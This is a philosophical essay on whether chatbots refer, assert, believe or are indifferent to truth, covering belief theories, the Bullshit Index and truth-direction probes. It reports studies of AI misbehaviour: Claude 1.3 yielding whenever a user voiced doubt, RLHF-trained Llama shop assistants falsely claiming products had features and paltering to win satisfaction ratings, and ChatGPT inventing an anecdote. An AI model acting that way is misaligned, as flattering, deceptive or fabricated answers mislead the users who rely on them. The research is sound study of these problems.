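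There may be another way for the model's name to refer, at least for the picture. Suppose the model writes "the tower on the left, which I'll call Bruno". The description gets its meaning from English, and the drawing determines which part fits it. Koch allows that a model could introduce a name by giving a description. The phrase "which I'll call" could then work like an automatic rule. Suppose a weather office's software gives the next name on a list to any storm above a certain wind speed. A storm that forms overnight then has a name before anyone at the office knows about it, so nobody intended to name that particular storm, although people did intend the rule.

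Marion Starlight is a harder case because nothing in the text identifies her. Her details might come from a state that tracks Robespierre, or they might be typical of the period and happen to fit him, in which case she is closer to a fictional character. The text could be the same either way, so researchers could try to find out by changing what the model encodes about Robespierre and seeing whether Marion Starlight's biography changes too. Even if most of a chatbot's words refer without help from its inner states, some of its new names may need that help.

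### What feedback adds

If the causal theory is right, a language model's words refer before feedback training begins. Suppose a base model and a fine-tuned model both print "Sydney is the capital of Australia". Both sentences are false because of what the words mean in English and because the capital is Canberra. This doesn't settle whether an inner state of either model misrepresented Australia, and the answer could differ between the two. A false output is therefore no evidence that training gave the model the function of being right.

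Post-training can still change what a word refers to. "Claude" was long used mostly as a name for people, such as the painter Claude Monet. Anthropic then named its model Claude and trained it to use the name for itself. This resembles the case of the aardvark called Napoleon, except that the new intention came from the company and the model acquired the new use through training.

### Saying something and asserting it

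Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, asks whether a model that answers a query with "The capital of France is Paris" has said something. The answer depends on what "said" means, and Green uses three categories from the philosopher J. L. Austin. A phatic act is producing words as part of a language, with sensitivity to its grammar. Someone can do this in Swahili without knowing what the sentence means. A locutionary act also requires knowing the meaning. An illocutionary act, such as asserting or warning, also commits the speaker to what is said, which is why actors on stage don't assert their lines even though they understand them.

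Green argues that models perform at least phatic acts, because they are sensitive to grammar, and that words used in such acts keep their ordinary meaning. Koch replies that even a phatic act requires an intention, since a cough that sounds like "go" isn't the word "go". Grammar also can't connect a name to its bearer. If Koch made up the name "Buguhajorishka" and a stranger happened to have it, Koch would not have referred to the stranger. That is a good reason to prefer the causal theory of reference. But Green is still right that the lack of any intention to tell us something doesn't show that the words have no meaning.

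Asserting something also requires commitment to it. If Sita asserts that the train leaves at nine, other people can hold her to it, and she should defend or withdraw the claim when someone challenges her. Chatbots withdraw claims too, but not always for good reasons. In the test by Sharma and colleagues, Claude 1.3 backed down almost every time a user expressed doubt. A person who did this would hardly be committed to their claims.

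Feedback could bring a model closer to asserting things. Penalties for wrong answers, for example, would teach it to hold back when unsure, as a careful speaker does. But the penalties would end with training, and a user who later received a wrong answer could not hold the model responsible. Often someone else is committed to what the model says. If a bank's chatbot states a fee, customers will hold the bank to it, as they would if the bank had printed the fee in a leaflet.

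Hattiangadi and Schoubye note that if a chatbot's outputs aren't assertions, they aren't testimony either, so it is unclear how people gain knowledge from them. They suggest that readers pretend a competent speaker wrote the text and choose the interpretation that will teach them the most. If someone asks a chatbot whether any mammals can fly and it answers "bats", readers take the word to mean the animals because the answer would otherwise be useless. If the words already refer, readers don't need to pretend. They can learn from a true sentence as they learn from a thermometer, provided that the sentence's source is reliable on the subject.

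## Whether a chatbot has beliefs or is indifferent to truth

People often say that ChatGPT "knows" or "thinks" something, while critics call it a bullshitter, indifferent to whether its answers are true. Perhaps a chatbot can inform people without believing anything, as a thermometer does. Whether either description is right depends on what a belief is and how belief is connected to truth.

### What it means for belief to aim at truth

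In the early 1970s the philosopher Bernard Williams proposed that beliefs aim at truth, and used this to explain why people can't believe things at will. If someone offers you a fortune to believe that Kraków is the capital of Poland, you can say that it is, but you can't simply adopt the belief. To believe it, you would have to take it to be true, and the money has no bearing on whether it is true.

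David Velleman later asked what separates belief from other states that treat something as true, such as assuming and imagining. Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Rational?*, give the example of someone who imagines being the head chef at a French restaurant. Imagining this isn't defective just because it is false, but believing it falsely would be, even if the belief made the person more confident in the kitchen. Velleman answered that the mind regulates beliefs for truth, forming and revising them in ways that tend to leave it with true ones. The person need not intend this, since mental processes they are unaware of can do the regulating. Ralph Wedgwood treated the "aim" of belief as a metaphor for the standard that a belief is correct if and only if its content is true.

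A fuel gauge has this sort of standard but not the kind of regulation Velleman described, because it can't respond to evidence that it is stuck. By contrast, a traveller who believes her train leaves at nine will change her mind if the departure board shows a later time, and change it back if she notices that the board is showing yesterday's times.

If the argument from post-training works, it gives some of a chatbot's states a standard like the gauge's, but it doesn't show that the chatbot regulates its own beliefs. A training program changed the weights when answers were wrong, much as natural selection changed the frog's eye. Neither the model nor the frog made these changes itself. The weights stay fixed after training, though a chatbot can still respond to new information during a conversation. If a user pastes in an official announcement that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków,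 the chatbot may give that answer for the rest of the conversation. This counts as regulation by evidence only if the response depends on how good the evidence is. Claude 1.3 did badly by this measure, because it gave in on nearly every question when a user merely expressed doubt. A model that accepted the announcement but kept its answer when a user only expressed doubt would be much closer to having beliefs in Velleman's sense.

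### Beliefs as the best way to make sense of behaviour

Daniel Dennett, an interpretationist, held that a system has beliefs if treating it as a believer predicts its behaviour well across a wide range of situations. He pointed out that the best way to predict a chess program's moves is usually to suppose that it wants to win and sees the threat to its queen. Chatbots do well by this standard. Someone who supposes that a chatbot believes Warsaw is the capital of Poland can predict its answers to many other questions, such as which river flows through the Polish capital.

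Donald Davidson set stricter conditions for belief. He argued that nobody can have just one belief. To credit someone with a belief about Warsaw, we must also credit them with many beliefs about cities and countries, most of them true, because we can make sense of a mistake only against a background of agreement. He also thought that a believer must understand that beliefs can be mistaken, and that this understanding comes from communicating with others about a shared world. A chatbot might meet the first requirement but not the second.

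Role-play is a difficulty for interpretationism. In the Turing test trials, GPT-4.5 was instructed to act as an introverted young person. For those five minutes, an observer could have predicted many of its messages by supposing that it believed it was human. Interpretationists can reply that we should consider more of its behaviour, because without the instructions GPT-4.5 would normally describe itself as an AI, just as an actor stops claiming to be king of Scotland after playing Macbeth. But the actor has his own opinions outside the play, whereas the chatbot's usual helpful manner may be another role, since developers trained it to behave that way. In that case the beliefs would belong to a character, and a new prompt could replace that character with another.

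### From answering to believing

Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, start from an everyday observation, that ChatGPT answers our questions. Their argument for belief runs as follows:

1. ChatGPT understands questions, such as what the capital of France is, and reliably answers them correctly.
2. Anything that reliably gives correct answers to a variety of questions on a topic knows things about that topic.
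3. Anything that knows things believes them.
4. So ChatGPT has beliefs.

Cappelen and Dever argue in similar steps from answering to acting, and from acting to having intentions and goals. They end up attributing a nearly complete mind to the chatbot, though they leave consciousness aside. *Deflating Deflationism* (2025), which examines arguments against attributing minds to language models, calls any view that attributes mental states to these models "inflationism" and cites their book as a broad defence of it.

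Cappelen and Dever present these connections as evidence of belief, but don't claim that belief consists in the behaviour. They imagine a man, Adam, who asks the chatbot Claude for the capital of Spain and agrees that "Madrid" answers his question, but denies that Claude knows the answer. They reply that if correct answers weren't evidence of knowledge, teachers could learn nothing about their students from exams. Adam also couldn't explain why Claude keeps getting such questions right.

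Hofweber and colleagues think correct answers aren't enough to show that a chatbot has knowledge. We can learn about words from a dictionary, or about the local wildlife from tracks in the snow, without supposing that the dictionary or the snow knows anything. Both are reliable because they carry information. Cappelen and Dever could point out that a chatbot, unlike snow, can answer questions nobody has asked before. But this difference may only show that the chatbot has general methods for using its information. Those methods might produce correct answers even if the chatbot has no state that does the other things beliefs do, such as guiding plans.

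The first step is also open to doubt. Cappelen and Dever give great weight to the judgement of hundreds of millions of users that ChatGPT understands them, and very little to reactions to Searle's room or the octopus. Ordinary judgements deserve some weight, but many people can make the same mistake for the same reason. Even ELIZA fooled some interrogators in the Turing test trials.

### Answers that change with the wording

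A chatbot's answers sometimes change when a question is reworded, whereas beliefs usually don't. Cappelen and Dever discuss a well-known example in which GPT-4 could say who Tom Cruise's mother was 79 per cent of the time but, given her name, could identify her only 33 per cent of the time. They also gave ChatGPT the old puzzle about ferrying a fox, a chicken and a bag of grain across a river, and it recommended several trips even though they had made the boat big enough for everything. It also told them about a man's feat of "channel hopping" and then, when asked, said that nobody could cross the English Channel on foot.

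One reply is that people do all this too. Eight-year-olds contradict themselves, make things up and ignore questions, yet nobody doubts that they have beliefs. Someone who has read that Mary Lee Pfeiffer is Tom Cruise's mother may also fail to recognize her name, because they were only interested in him. The chatbot examples come from models that are several generations old, so they are poor evidence about current ones. But the reply doesn't depend on models improving, because if inconsistency ruled out belief, it would rule out most human beliefs.

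It is less helpful when we want to know what a particular model believes. Suppose we ask the model to name Australia's capital in ten different ways. If it answers "Canberra" nine times, we can credit it with that belief and treat the tenth answer as a slip. If it answers "Canberra" five times and "Sydney" five times, neither belief explains the pattern, and the wording of the question predicts the answer better. People can be this inconsistent too. Pollsters know that people are more willing to say the government should "not allow" something than to say it should "forbid" it. But we can often look at what people do as well. Someone who wavers when asked about Australia's capital may still book a flight to Canberra to visit the parliament.

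### Inner states that guide action

Representationalists think a belief is an inner state that has content and plays a particular role, which includes combining with desires to produce action. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2026) therefore ask first whether a model has states that represent the world, and then whether it has stable dispositions to act.

They argue that language models meet the main conditions of the rival theories of representational content, such as carrying information and having been selected. They add Jerry Fodor's condition that a system should reason with its representations in ways we recognise from everyday psychology, and take research on models' internal pictures of the world as evidence that models meet it. On their account, the candidates for mental states are the temporary patterns of activity that a prompt produces, while the weights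 are more like stored knowledge.

They are less confident about action. They argue that the test is whether a chatbot's outputs are stable enough for goals to be their best explanation. Its behaviour in games suggests that it can form and carry out plans, but they don't consider the evidence decisive. Suppose a chatbot with access to a booking site is asked to arrange a trip to Australia's parliament. If it chooses flights to Canberra, checks hotels near the parliament, and rejects a cheaper fare to Sydney, a single state representing Canberra as the capital could explain all three choices. The case for belief would be weaker if a slightly different request led it to choose Sydney.

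Interpretationists can object that this gives too much weight to a system's internal workings. If an alien behaved sensibly for years, we would credit it with beliefs before anyone had examined its brain. Representationalists can accept the behaviour as evidence of belief but insist, as Block did, that the process that produces it also matters.

Representationalists have more trouble with a network in which one state tracks the facts and another controls the answer. The assistants that agreed with a user who named the wrong author of a famous poem may be an example. If such a network still represents the real author, we have to decide whether it believes what it represents or what it prints. With people, we can usually decide by looking at how they act. But a chatbot that only produces text acts by printing its answer, which can change with the prompt.

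### Attitudes that are only partly like belief

The philosopher David Chalmers has proposed looking for generalised attitudes in AI systems. These are states that relate to propositions the way beliefs and desires do, but they need not match the human kind. For example, a chatbot might have a state that guides its answers about Warsaw and plays a role in its inferences but doesn't outlast the conversation. We could describe what the state does and leave open whether to call it a belief.

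This makes the question easier to study, but if the standard is too loose, even a controller that holds a machine at a set speed has a belief-like attitude to that speed. People who say that a chatbot believes something usually expect more than this, for instance that it will stand by its answer, or that it would be lying if it gave a different one. A defender of generalised attitudes can check each of these expectations separately, and some may hold for a given model while others fail. They would also need to ask separately whether a chatbot can be indifferent to the truth.

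### The argument that ChatGPT isn't rational enough to think

Stoljar and Zhang (2024), in *Why ChatGPT doesn’t think*, argue that no such inventory is needed:

1. Thinkers are by their nature rational.
2. If ChatGPT thinks, it isn't rational, because it doesn't respond correctly to its evidence.
3. So ChatGPT doesn't think.

If ChatGPT did think, it would have to be rational by the first premise and not rational by the second.

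The argument depends on what "by their nature" means. Dogs are by nature four-legged, but a dog that has lost a leg is still a dog. If thinkers can fall short of their nature in the same way, ChatGPT could be an irrational thinker. The argument therefore needs the stronger claim that anything that thinks responds correctly to its evidence at least some of the time. That claim is plausible, and people meet this standard despite their biases. The second premise must then be that ChatGPT doesn't meet even this minimum.

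Whether a chatbot responds to evidence depends on what counts as its evidence. If the text of the prompt counts, chatbots often respond to it correctly, as when they take a date from a pasted letter and work out a deadline. A critic can say that they respond only to patterns of words and never to what the letter is evidence for. The critic is then denying that chatbots' states are about the world, and someone persuaded by the argument from post-training will disagree.

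Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, reply that models might think without being rational. Hearing "salt" can make someone think of pepper, although salt is no reason to believe anything about pepper. They suggest that language models, if they think at all, probably think only by this kind of association. Researchers have found circuits for multi-step symbolic reasoning inside some models, which is evidence against the claim that models think only by association. It would also be odd for a purely associative mind to have beliefs, because links like the one between salt and pepper aren't correct or incorrect, so nothing in such a mind would aim at truth.

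### Which models ought to be consistent

Hofweber and colleagues ask which language models ought to have coherent beliefs, whether or not they actually do. Something can be irrational only if norms of rationality apply to it, which is why a person with contradictory beliefs is irrational and a toaster isn't. They grant that models have states that represent the world, and ask whether truth is the standard of correctness for any of those states.

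They think a model that has only been pre-trained usually has no beliefs, because its internal representations serve to predict text rather than to be true. It might represent the world accurately to help it predict text, but a false and simpler representation would serve that purpose if it predicted the text better.

As in the argument from post-training, Hofweber and colleagues think RLHF can make truth part of what the model's states are supposed to achieve. They mention other routes to the same result, such as connecting the model to a camera or pre-training it on text that developers chose because it was true. Pre-training on text that merely happened to be true would not be enough.

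On this view, the same reasoning applies to coherence. Text from the internet contradicts itself, so a base model that continues one web page with "Warsaw" and another with "Kraków" may be doing what it should. Human beliefs ought to be consistent because they aim to fit a world that contains no contradictions. A model fine-tuned for truthfulness has acquired a similar aim, so its contradictions are faults. Unstable answers therefore don't show that a fine-tuned model has no beliefs, since it may have beliefs that violate the norm of consistency.

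However, the argument has a gap, because having truth as a standard is only a minimum requirement for belief, and a fuel gauge meets something very like it. Hofweber and colleagues conclude only that fine-tuned models "might well have beliefs". They also recognise that feedback may connect a model to what raters believe rather than to the truth, and they compare this with the old worry that our senses connect us only to appearances. But we can use perception to correct its own mistakes, for instance by walking closer to a horse that looked like a dog, whereas a model can't go back and check a rater's verdict.

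To say how strongly a model believes something, Hofweber and colleagues need a probability for a whole claim, while the network supplies only probabilities for tokens. Their solution is to ask, "Is it the case that p?" If A is the total probability of all affirmative replies and D the total probability of all negative ones, the model's credence, or degree of belief, is

cr(p) = A / (A + D).

Suppose that 60 per cent of the probability goes to replies like "yes" and "indeed", 20 per cent to replies like "no", and the rest to evasions. The model's credence in the claim is then 0.6 / 0.8, or 0.75. The formula can also be used to test coherence, since the credence in a claim and the credence in its negation should add up to one. If the model also had a credence of 0.4 in the negation, the total would be 1.15, and its credences would be incoherent.

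This measures what Hofweber and colleagues call revealed belief. They warn that the measure won't work for a model that can answer contrary to its beliefs.

### The charge of bullshit

In his 1986 essay *On Bullshit*, Harry Frankfurt distinguished the bullshitter from the liar. A liar has to keep track of the truth to lead people away from it. In a passage quoted by Language Log's *ChatGPT is bullshit*, Frankfurt described the bullshitter's motive as "unconcerned with how the things about which he speaks truly are". His example is an orator who praises his country's founders on a national holiday. What the orator says may be true, but he doesn't care whether the audience learns any history, as long as they think of him as a patriot.

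Michael Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater argued in 2024 that ChatGPT produces at least "soft" bullshit, meaning that it is indifferent to the truth but doesn't intend to mislead its audience about what it is doing. "Hard" bullshit involves both indifference and that intention. They treat indifference as the absence of concern for truth, so a system with no attitudes at all would count as indifferent. Whether a chatbot can produce hard bullshit depends on whether it can have intentions.

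If indifference to truth is only a lack of concern for it, many things are indifferent, including the wind. But the wind isn't bullshitting when it makes a "shh" sound in the trees. *Is ChatGPT Really Bullshit?* objects that Frankfurt's concept doesn't apply to a system that isn't an agent. The philosopher Sarah Fisher avoids this problem by defining mindless bullshitting as responding to a request for facts with a claim whose truth the system hasn't assessed. Unlike the wind, chatbots have a role in conversation that depends on their words having meaning, and developers designed them for that role.

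Under Fisher's definition, safeguards could also stop a chatbot from bullshitting, even if it still had no mind. In October 2023, Fisher asked ChatGPT to describe the time when John Major, a former British prime minister, fell in a pond. It produced a detailed story about a garden party in 1992. A month later, it replied to the same prompt that there was no record of the incident. Fisher suggests that safeguards could check an answer against reliable sources before the user sees it, or pass the question to a system that computes the answer from stored data.

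But the definition is too strict about how a speaker must assess a claim. Most people who say that Paris is the capital of France don't check anything first. We don't accuse them of bullshitting, because they learned the fact in a way that tends to produce true beliefs and would hesitate if they weren't sure. A chatbot might likewise answer from memory without bullshitting if its training rewarded accurate answers and admitting ignorance. Whether it would also need to check its answers separately would depend on how well the training worked.

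### What the charge leaves out

Many people who make the charge don't consider this possibility. In *Learning from AI's Bullshit*, Landes (2025) argues that language models only predict likely next words, so they don't care whether they have named the right capital of Canada, and "there's nothing there to do the caring". The article never mentions fine-tuning or feedback, and its argument commits what Millière and Buckner call the redescription fallacy.

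Landes also suggests a useful test for bullshit. Suppose a friend wants people to think he is an insomniac. If he knows how much he slept and always lies by understating it, you can infer from his claim of three hours that he slept longer. If he has no idea how much he slept and is bullshitting, you can't infer anything about how long he slept from what he says. By this test, a chatbot's answers about capital cities aren't bullshit, because they are very good evidence of what the capitals are. Landes could reply that the connection to the truth comes from the training text and not from any concern of the model's. That would be a fair defence of the claim that nobody is there to care, but it gives us no reason to treat the chatbot's answers as uninformative, like the bullshitting friend's.

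Cappelen and Dever answer the charge differently, arguing that ChatGPT came to aim at truth because millions of people were trying to say true things when they wrote its training text, and training kept the weights that did well on that text. They compare this to a child who grows up among people who mostly tell the truth. But pre-training also rewards matching the text's falsehoods, and Hofweber and colleagues' distinction between text that happens to be true and text chosen for being true applies here. The charge is harder to sustain against a model that developers later trained for accuracy, a reply Cappelen and Dever could have used.

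Leading models differ widely in how often they guess. If next-word prediction alone made a chatbot a bullshitter, all chatbots should deserve the label equally. *When the Wrong AI Gets Called “Bullshit”* gives an informal example of how models differ. Asked what happened to Gaul if Rome conquered Julius Caesar, ChatGPT tended to question the premise, while DeepSeek's model tended to answer as if it were true. Further training can therefore affect how a model treats the truth, but not always for the better.

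### The Bullshit Index

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Bullshit*, tried to measure whether RLHF makes models more indifferent to truth. Their Bullshit Index compares what a model claims with an estimate of what it believes:

BI = 1 − |r|, where r = ((μ₁ − μ₀) / σ) × √(q(1 − q)).

Here r is the correlation between belief and claim. For each statement, the model's belief is a number between 0 and 1, and its claim is either yes or no. The average belief is μ₁ when the claim is yes and μ₀ when it is no. The standard deviation of all the beliefs is σ, and q is the share of claims that are yes.

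An example with invented numbers shows how the index behaves. A shop assistant believes to different degrees that each of four products has a certain feature, and tells customers yes or no about each.

| Belief that the product has it | Honest | Overeager | Unrelated | Lying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | yes | yes | yes | no |
| 0.8 | yes | yes | no | no |
| 0.2 | no | yes | no | yes |
| 0.1 | no | no | yes | yes |
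| **Correlation** | 0.99 | 0.65 | 0 | −0.99 |
| **Bullshit Index** | 0.01 | 0.35 | 1 | 0.01 |

As Frankfurt's distinction requires, the liar scores as low as the honest assistant, because a liar's claims also depend on what the liar believes. An honest assistant with mistaken beliefs would score low too.

Liang and colleagues simulated an online shop in which a customer asked a model for a product with a particular feature. Only the model could see the list of product features. Across 3,600 scenarios, the researchers varied whether the list showed that the cheapest product had the feature, showed that it didn't, or omitted this information. They compared two small Llama models with versions trained with RLHF for immediate user satisfaction. The table gives the percentage of replies that claimed the cheapest product had the feature.

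| Product list | Llama 3 before | Llama 3 after | Llama 2 before | Llama 2 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature present | 87.5 | 97.8 | 76.5 | 94.5 |
| Not stated | 20.9 | 84.5 | 22.3 | 79.1 |
| Feature absent | 11.8 | 67.9 | 18.8 | 70.9 |

In one example, a customer wanted a microwave oven with a quick-start button. Before RLHF, the model replied that two of the ovens had one and that the list didn't specify whether the third did. After RLHF, it replied that all three had one and recommended the third as the cheapest. During the same training, the Bullshit Index rose from 0.379 to 0.665, and the share of replies that received the top satisfaction rating rose to more than 80 per cent.

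### What the index assumes about belief

Liang and colleagues asked a model whether the product had the feature, told it to answer 1 for yes or 2 for no, and took the probability of the reply's first token as the model's degree of belief. This measure is close to Hofweber and colleagues' credence, so their warning about models that answer contrary to their beliefs also applies. The index is valid only if the model reveals its belief in the multiple-choice answer even when it misleads the customer.

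That assumption has some support, because the training rewarded what the model told customers and so was less likely to distort its answers to a plain question about the product. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model became less committed to reporting the truth rather than more confused about it. A sceptic can say that the two prompts produce two kinds of text and that neither reveals a belief. On that view, the index measures how far the model's answers depend on the kind of prompt, which is useful to know but isn't indifference to truth in Frankfurt's sense.

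Anyone who uses the index to support the charge of bullshit must therefore accept that models have something like beliefs. Liang and colleagues accept this and describe a model as having "effective" beliefs and intentions. Landes can't use their result in the same way, because Landes holds that the model has no beliefs to compare with its claims.

The index is also unreliable when beliefs vary little. In a further test, Liang and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o scenarios in which the prompt always stated something bad about a product or service, and checked whether the models disclosed it. The scores were 0.952 and 0.987, close to the maximum of 1. But a model that recognised the problem every time would have nearly the same degree of belief in every scenario, so there would be little variation in belief for its claims to correlate with. It could score near 1 while disclosing most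 of the problems. The published scores also don't match the correlations printed beside them, −0.48 and −0.13, which would give 0.52 and 0.87 by the formula.

Another finding by Liang and colleagues suggests that "indifference" may be the wrong word for what the shop assistants learned. They had a language model label replies for several kinds of misleading speech, including paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Paltering became much more common after RLHF, and it was linked to a larger loss for customers than before. A person who palters usually has to keep track of the truth to avoid stating a falsehood, so this looks more like deception than bullshit. The labels are uncertain, though, because people who judged a sample of replies for paltering agreed with one another only slightly more often than they would have by chance.

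None of this undermines the finding that, in the shop, the models made many more false or unsupported claims after RLHF. The raters rewarded satisfaction before anyone had used the product, and what the models learned reflects that. The project page for *Machine Bullshit* reports that such problems fell sharply when the feedback came after a simulation of what happened next. A customer who has looked for the quick-start button and found it missing will give a different rating from one who has only been told about it.

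To tell whether the assistant believed its promise about the button, we would need evidence beyond its own answers. Researchers have looked for such evidence in the network's internal activity.

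## Tests that look for beliefs inside the model

Researchers have to decide what would count as a belief before they can look for one in a network's activity. They can see every number inside a model, change any of them, and rerun it from the same starting point, which nobody can do with a living brain, but nothing marks what the numbers represent. Some philosophers have therefore tried to turn definitions of representation and belief into procedures that researchers could carry out on a real network.

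### Changing a noun from singular to plural

Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* starts from three conditions that philosophers of cognitive science widely accept. A pattern of activity represents a property of the input if it carries information about the property, the system uses that information to do its task, and the pattern could misrepresent the property. One of Harding's examples is grammatical number. After "the man with the children", a good model predicts "is" rather than "are", even though the nearest noun is plural.

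To test for information, researchers train a probe to read "singular" or "plural" from the activity, and try it on new sentences. The result sets a minimum for the mutual information between number and activity:

I(number, activity) ≥ H(number) − L,

where L is the probe's average penalty in bits, calculated as in pre-training but with logarithms to base 2. If singular and plural subjects are equally common, H(number) is one bit. A probe with an average penalty of 0.2 bits then shows that the activity carries at least 0.8 bits about number.

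The information a state carries doesn't determine what would count as an error, as in the case of the frog and the pellet. *Use and usability* (2026) adds the example of a person whose glasses shift the image sideways. The wearer reaches to one side of an object, even though their inner state carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's.

A successful probe also doesn't show that the network uses the information. To test this, researchers change the activity until probes can no longer tell singular from plural, then check which verb the model predicts. If the model gave "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent before the change, and gives each 50 per cent afterwards, that is good evidence that it was using the information about number. If it now gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the change has altered the tense but not the number. Harding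 therefore requires that probes for other properties, such as tense, give nearly the same readings as before. The network might also extract number differently from any one probe, so researchers should train several and check that the change affects them all.

Similar experiments on real models have worked. Millière and Buckner cite a 2022 study by Lasri and colleagues in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

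A test for misrepresentation starts with an error the model makes. Suppose the language model BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it has represented "waltzes" as a verb. The researcher changes the model's internal activity so that probes classify the word as a noun, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the model now rates the sentence as more acceptable. If this change corrects the answer, the original state probably misrepresented the word.

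Whether an answer has improved depends on the task, which Harding lets the researcher choose. The choice matters little for grammar, where "is" is both correct and what people usually write. It matters more for Australia's capital, where the correct answer and the most likely text can differ. Harding deliberately sets aside whether a model has a task of its own, independent of anyone's interpretation. So the procedure can show that a state is wrong relative to a given task, but not that the task is the model's own.

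### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Grammatical number is a property of the text, whereas a belief about Canberra should be correct or incorrect about Australia. Economists can find out what people believe about such things by paying them for accurate forecasts. Suppose someone announces a probability x for a claim and receives 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if it turns out true and 1 − x² if it turns out false. A person who is 70 per cent sure can expect 79 cents for saying 70 per cent but only 75 cents for saying 90 per cent, so the payments reward people for reporting how sure they are. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, point out that this method doesn't work on a language model, which can't receive the money and might not want it.

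They propose looking inside the model for a state that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses when working out what to write. They give four conditions for calling such a state belief-like:

- Accuracy: the marks are mostly right for sentences on which we would expect the model to have true beliefs.
- Coherence: a sentence and its negation get opposite marks, rewordings get the same mark, and the marks extend to combinations such as "Warsaw is in Poland and Paris is in France".
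- Uniformity: the same method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers, plants and other subjects.
- Use: the model relies on the marks in producing its output, in the way that a believer relies on beliefs.

All four conditions are matters of degree. Herrmann and Levinstein don't add Harding's condition about misrepresentation, because a state that can mark a sentence as true can also mark a false one as true.

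They illustrate use with a model that recommends an umbrella over a newspaper or an apple for a walk in the rain. Researchers then shift its state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity. If it now recommends the newspaper, the state was guiding its advice. In most cases the model's behaviour is harder to predict, because what a believer does also depends on its goals. A model that wanted to mislead people would also do better with true beliefs.

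Suppose a model has a state that registers only how closely two names are associated in text.

| Sentence | Is it true? | State |
|---|---|---|
| Warsaw is in Poland | Yes | Strong |
| Warsaw is in Peru | No | Weak |
| Warsaw is not in Poland | No | Strong |
| Warsaw is not in Peru | Yes | Weak |

The state would be perfectly accurate if tested only on sentences without "not". It might work equally well on sentences about authors and their books, which would make it fairly uniform, and the model could well use it to choose words. But it fails the coherence condition completely, because it is the same for a sentence and its negation.

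### Early probes and the word "not"

The first probes for truth had much the same fault. In 2023 Azaria and Mitchell trained classifiers on a model's activity as it processed true and false sentences, and reported high accuracy. Levinstein and Herrmann noticed that the sentences included no negations, and when they added some, accuracy on a set of common facts fell from over 80 per cent to between 40 and 60 per cent, where guessing would score about 50. Accuracy fell this far even for probes trained on other negated sentences.

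In 2022 Burns and colleagues trained a probe without labeling sentences as true or false. They trained it mainly for coherence, so that its probabilities for a statement and its negation should add up to about one. This can work even for questions nobody can answer, such as whether the number of stars in the Milky Way is even. But many properties besides truth are coherent in this way. For most statements, for example, either the statement or its negation is true in the Sherlock Holmes stories, but not both. The probes were also fragile when Levinstein and Herrmann reworded the sentences.

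Marks and Tegmark then argued in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) that models mark truth by a direction in their activity. Suppose h is the list of numbers that represents the sentence at some layer and μ is the average of these lists over many sentences. The probe computes

P(true) = σ(w · (h − μ)),

where σ is the logistic function used for reward models. The vector w is the truth direction, and moving the activity along it raises the probe's estimate that the sentence is true. Marks and Tegmark found directions that carried over to new topics and sentence structures. They also asked models whether statements were true and changed the activity along the direction to see whether the verdict changed, which is a test of use. But in some cases, statements about where cities are and the negations of those statements had different truth directions.

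In 2024 Bürger and colleagues explained the trouble with negation by proposing two directions. One, t_G, marks truth in general. The other, t_P, marks truth in ordinary sentences but points the wrong way for sentences with "not". On a simplified version of this proposal, truth or falsity shifts the activity by ±(t_G + t_P) for ordinary sentences and ±(t_G − t_P) for negated ones. A probe trained on ordinary sentences learns the direction t_G + t_P. Its score for a negated sentence is then

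±(t_G + t_P) · (t_G − t_P) = ±(|t_G|² − |t_P|²),

with plus for true sentences and minus for false ones. If t_G is longer than t_P, the probe gets negated sentences right. If they are equally long, it can't tell true from false, and if t_P is longer, it gets them backwards.

Poulis, Crovella and Terzi (2026), in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs*, found all three stages in one network, the 32-layer chat model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. At layer 7, the polarity direction t_P accounted for about 38 per cent of the variation related to truth, and t_G for about 10 per cent. At layer 12, which Bürger and colleagues had studied, each accounted for about 33 per cent. In later layers, t_G accounted for more than t_P. As the calculation predicts, probes trained on sentences like "The city of Paris is in France" classified such sentences almost perfectly from layer 4 onward, but between layers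 4 and 10 they systematically classified true negated sentences as false and false ones as true.

So the early layers contain something like the association state in the table, and the network seems to compute the effect of "not" over successive layers. Researchers who probed only layer 7 could have wrongly concluded that the model is incoherent because they looked too early in the network.

### Whether one marker covers everything

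The right layer to probe also depends on the kind of sentence. Poulis and colleagues could read the truth of simple facts in the early to middle layers. They could read the truth of sums, and of sentences such as "Exactly 2 of the following cities are in Germany: Athens, Paris, Munich, Beijing, Dortmund", only in much later layers. When the list had just two cities, truth was readable as early as for simple facts, presumably because the model could check both cities without counting. Probes trained on one kind of sentence transferred poorly to others when the answer depended on calculating and remembering intermediate results.

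That seems to count against uniformity, but Herrmann and Levinstein allow some variation of this kind. Someone judging "A and B" might first settle A, then B, then the combination, so a network might reasonably mark longer sentences at later layers. A method that followed a rule for where to look could still be uniform, but nobody yet has a rule that covers all sentences.

Probe results also depend on the prompt. Poulis and colleagues found that telling the model to assess whether a statement is correct changed the direction of the probes and could make them transfer better to other facts. They also cite a 2025 study in which adding a premise before a statement changed how a probe classified it. That could be a strength, but only if the premise was a reason to change, since a believer should change its mind in response to evidence.

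Simple sentences may show the marker most clearly. In *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025), probes trained on plain factual statements generally did better on MMLU, a large set of exam questions, than probes trained on the exam questions themselves.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, compared many more kinds of truth. Their sentences included definitions, empirical facts, logical inferences, facts about fiction ("Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor") and statements about ethical behaviour. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen true case above a randomly chosen false one, so guessing scores 0.5, a perfect probe scores 1, and a probe that gets everything backwards scores 0. In Llama-3.3-70B, probes trained on any one of the five types worked well on the other four.

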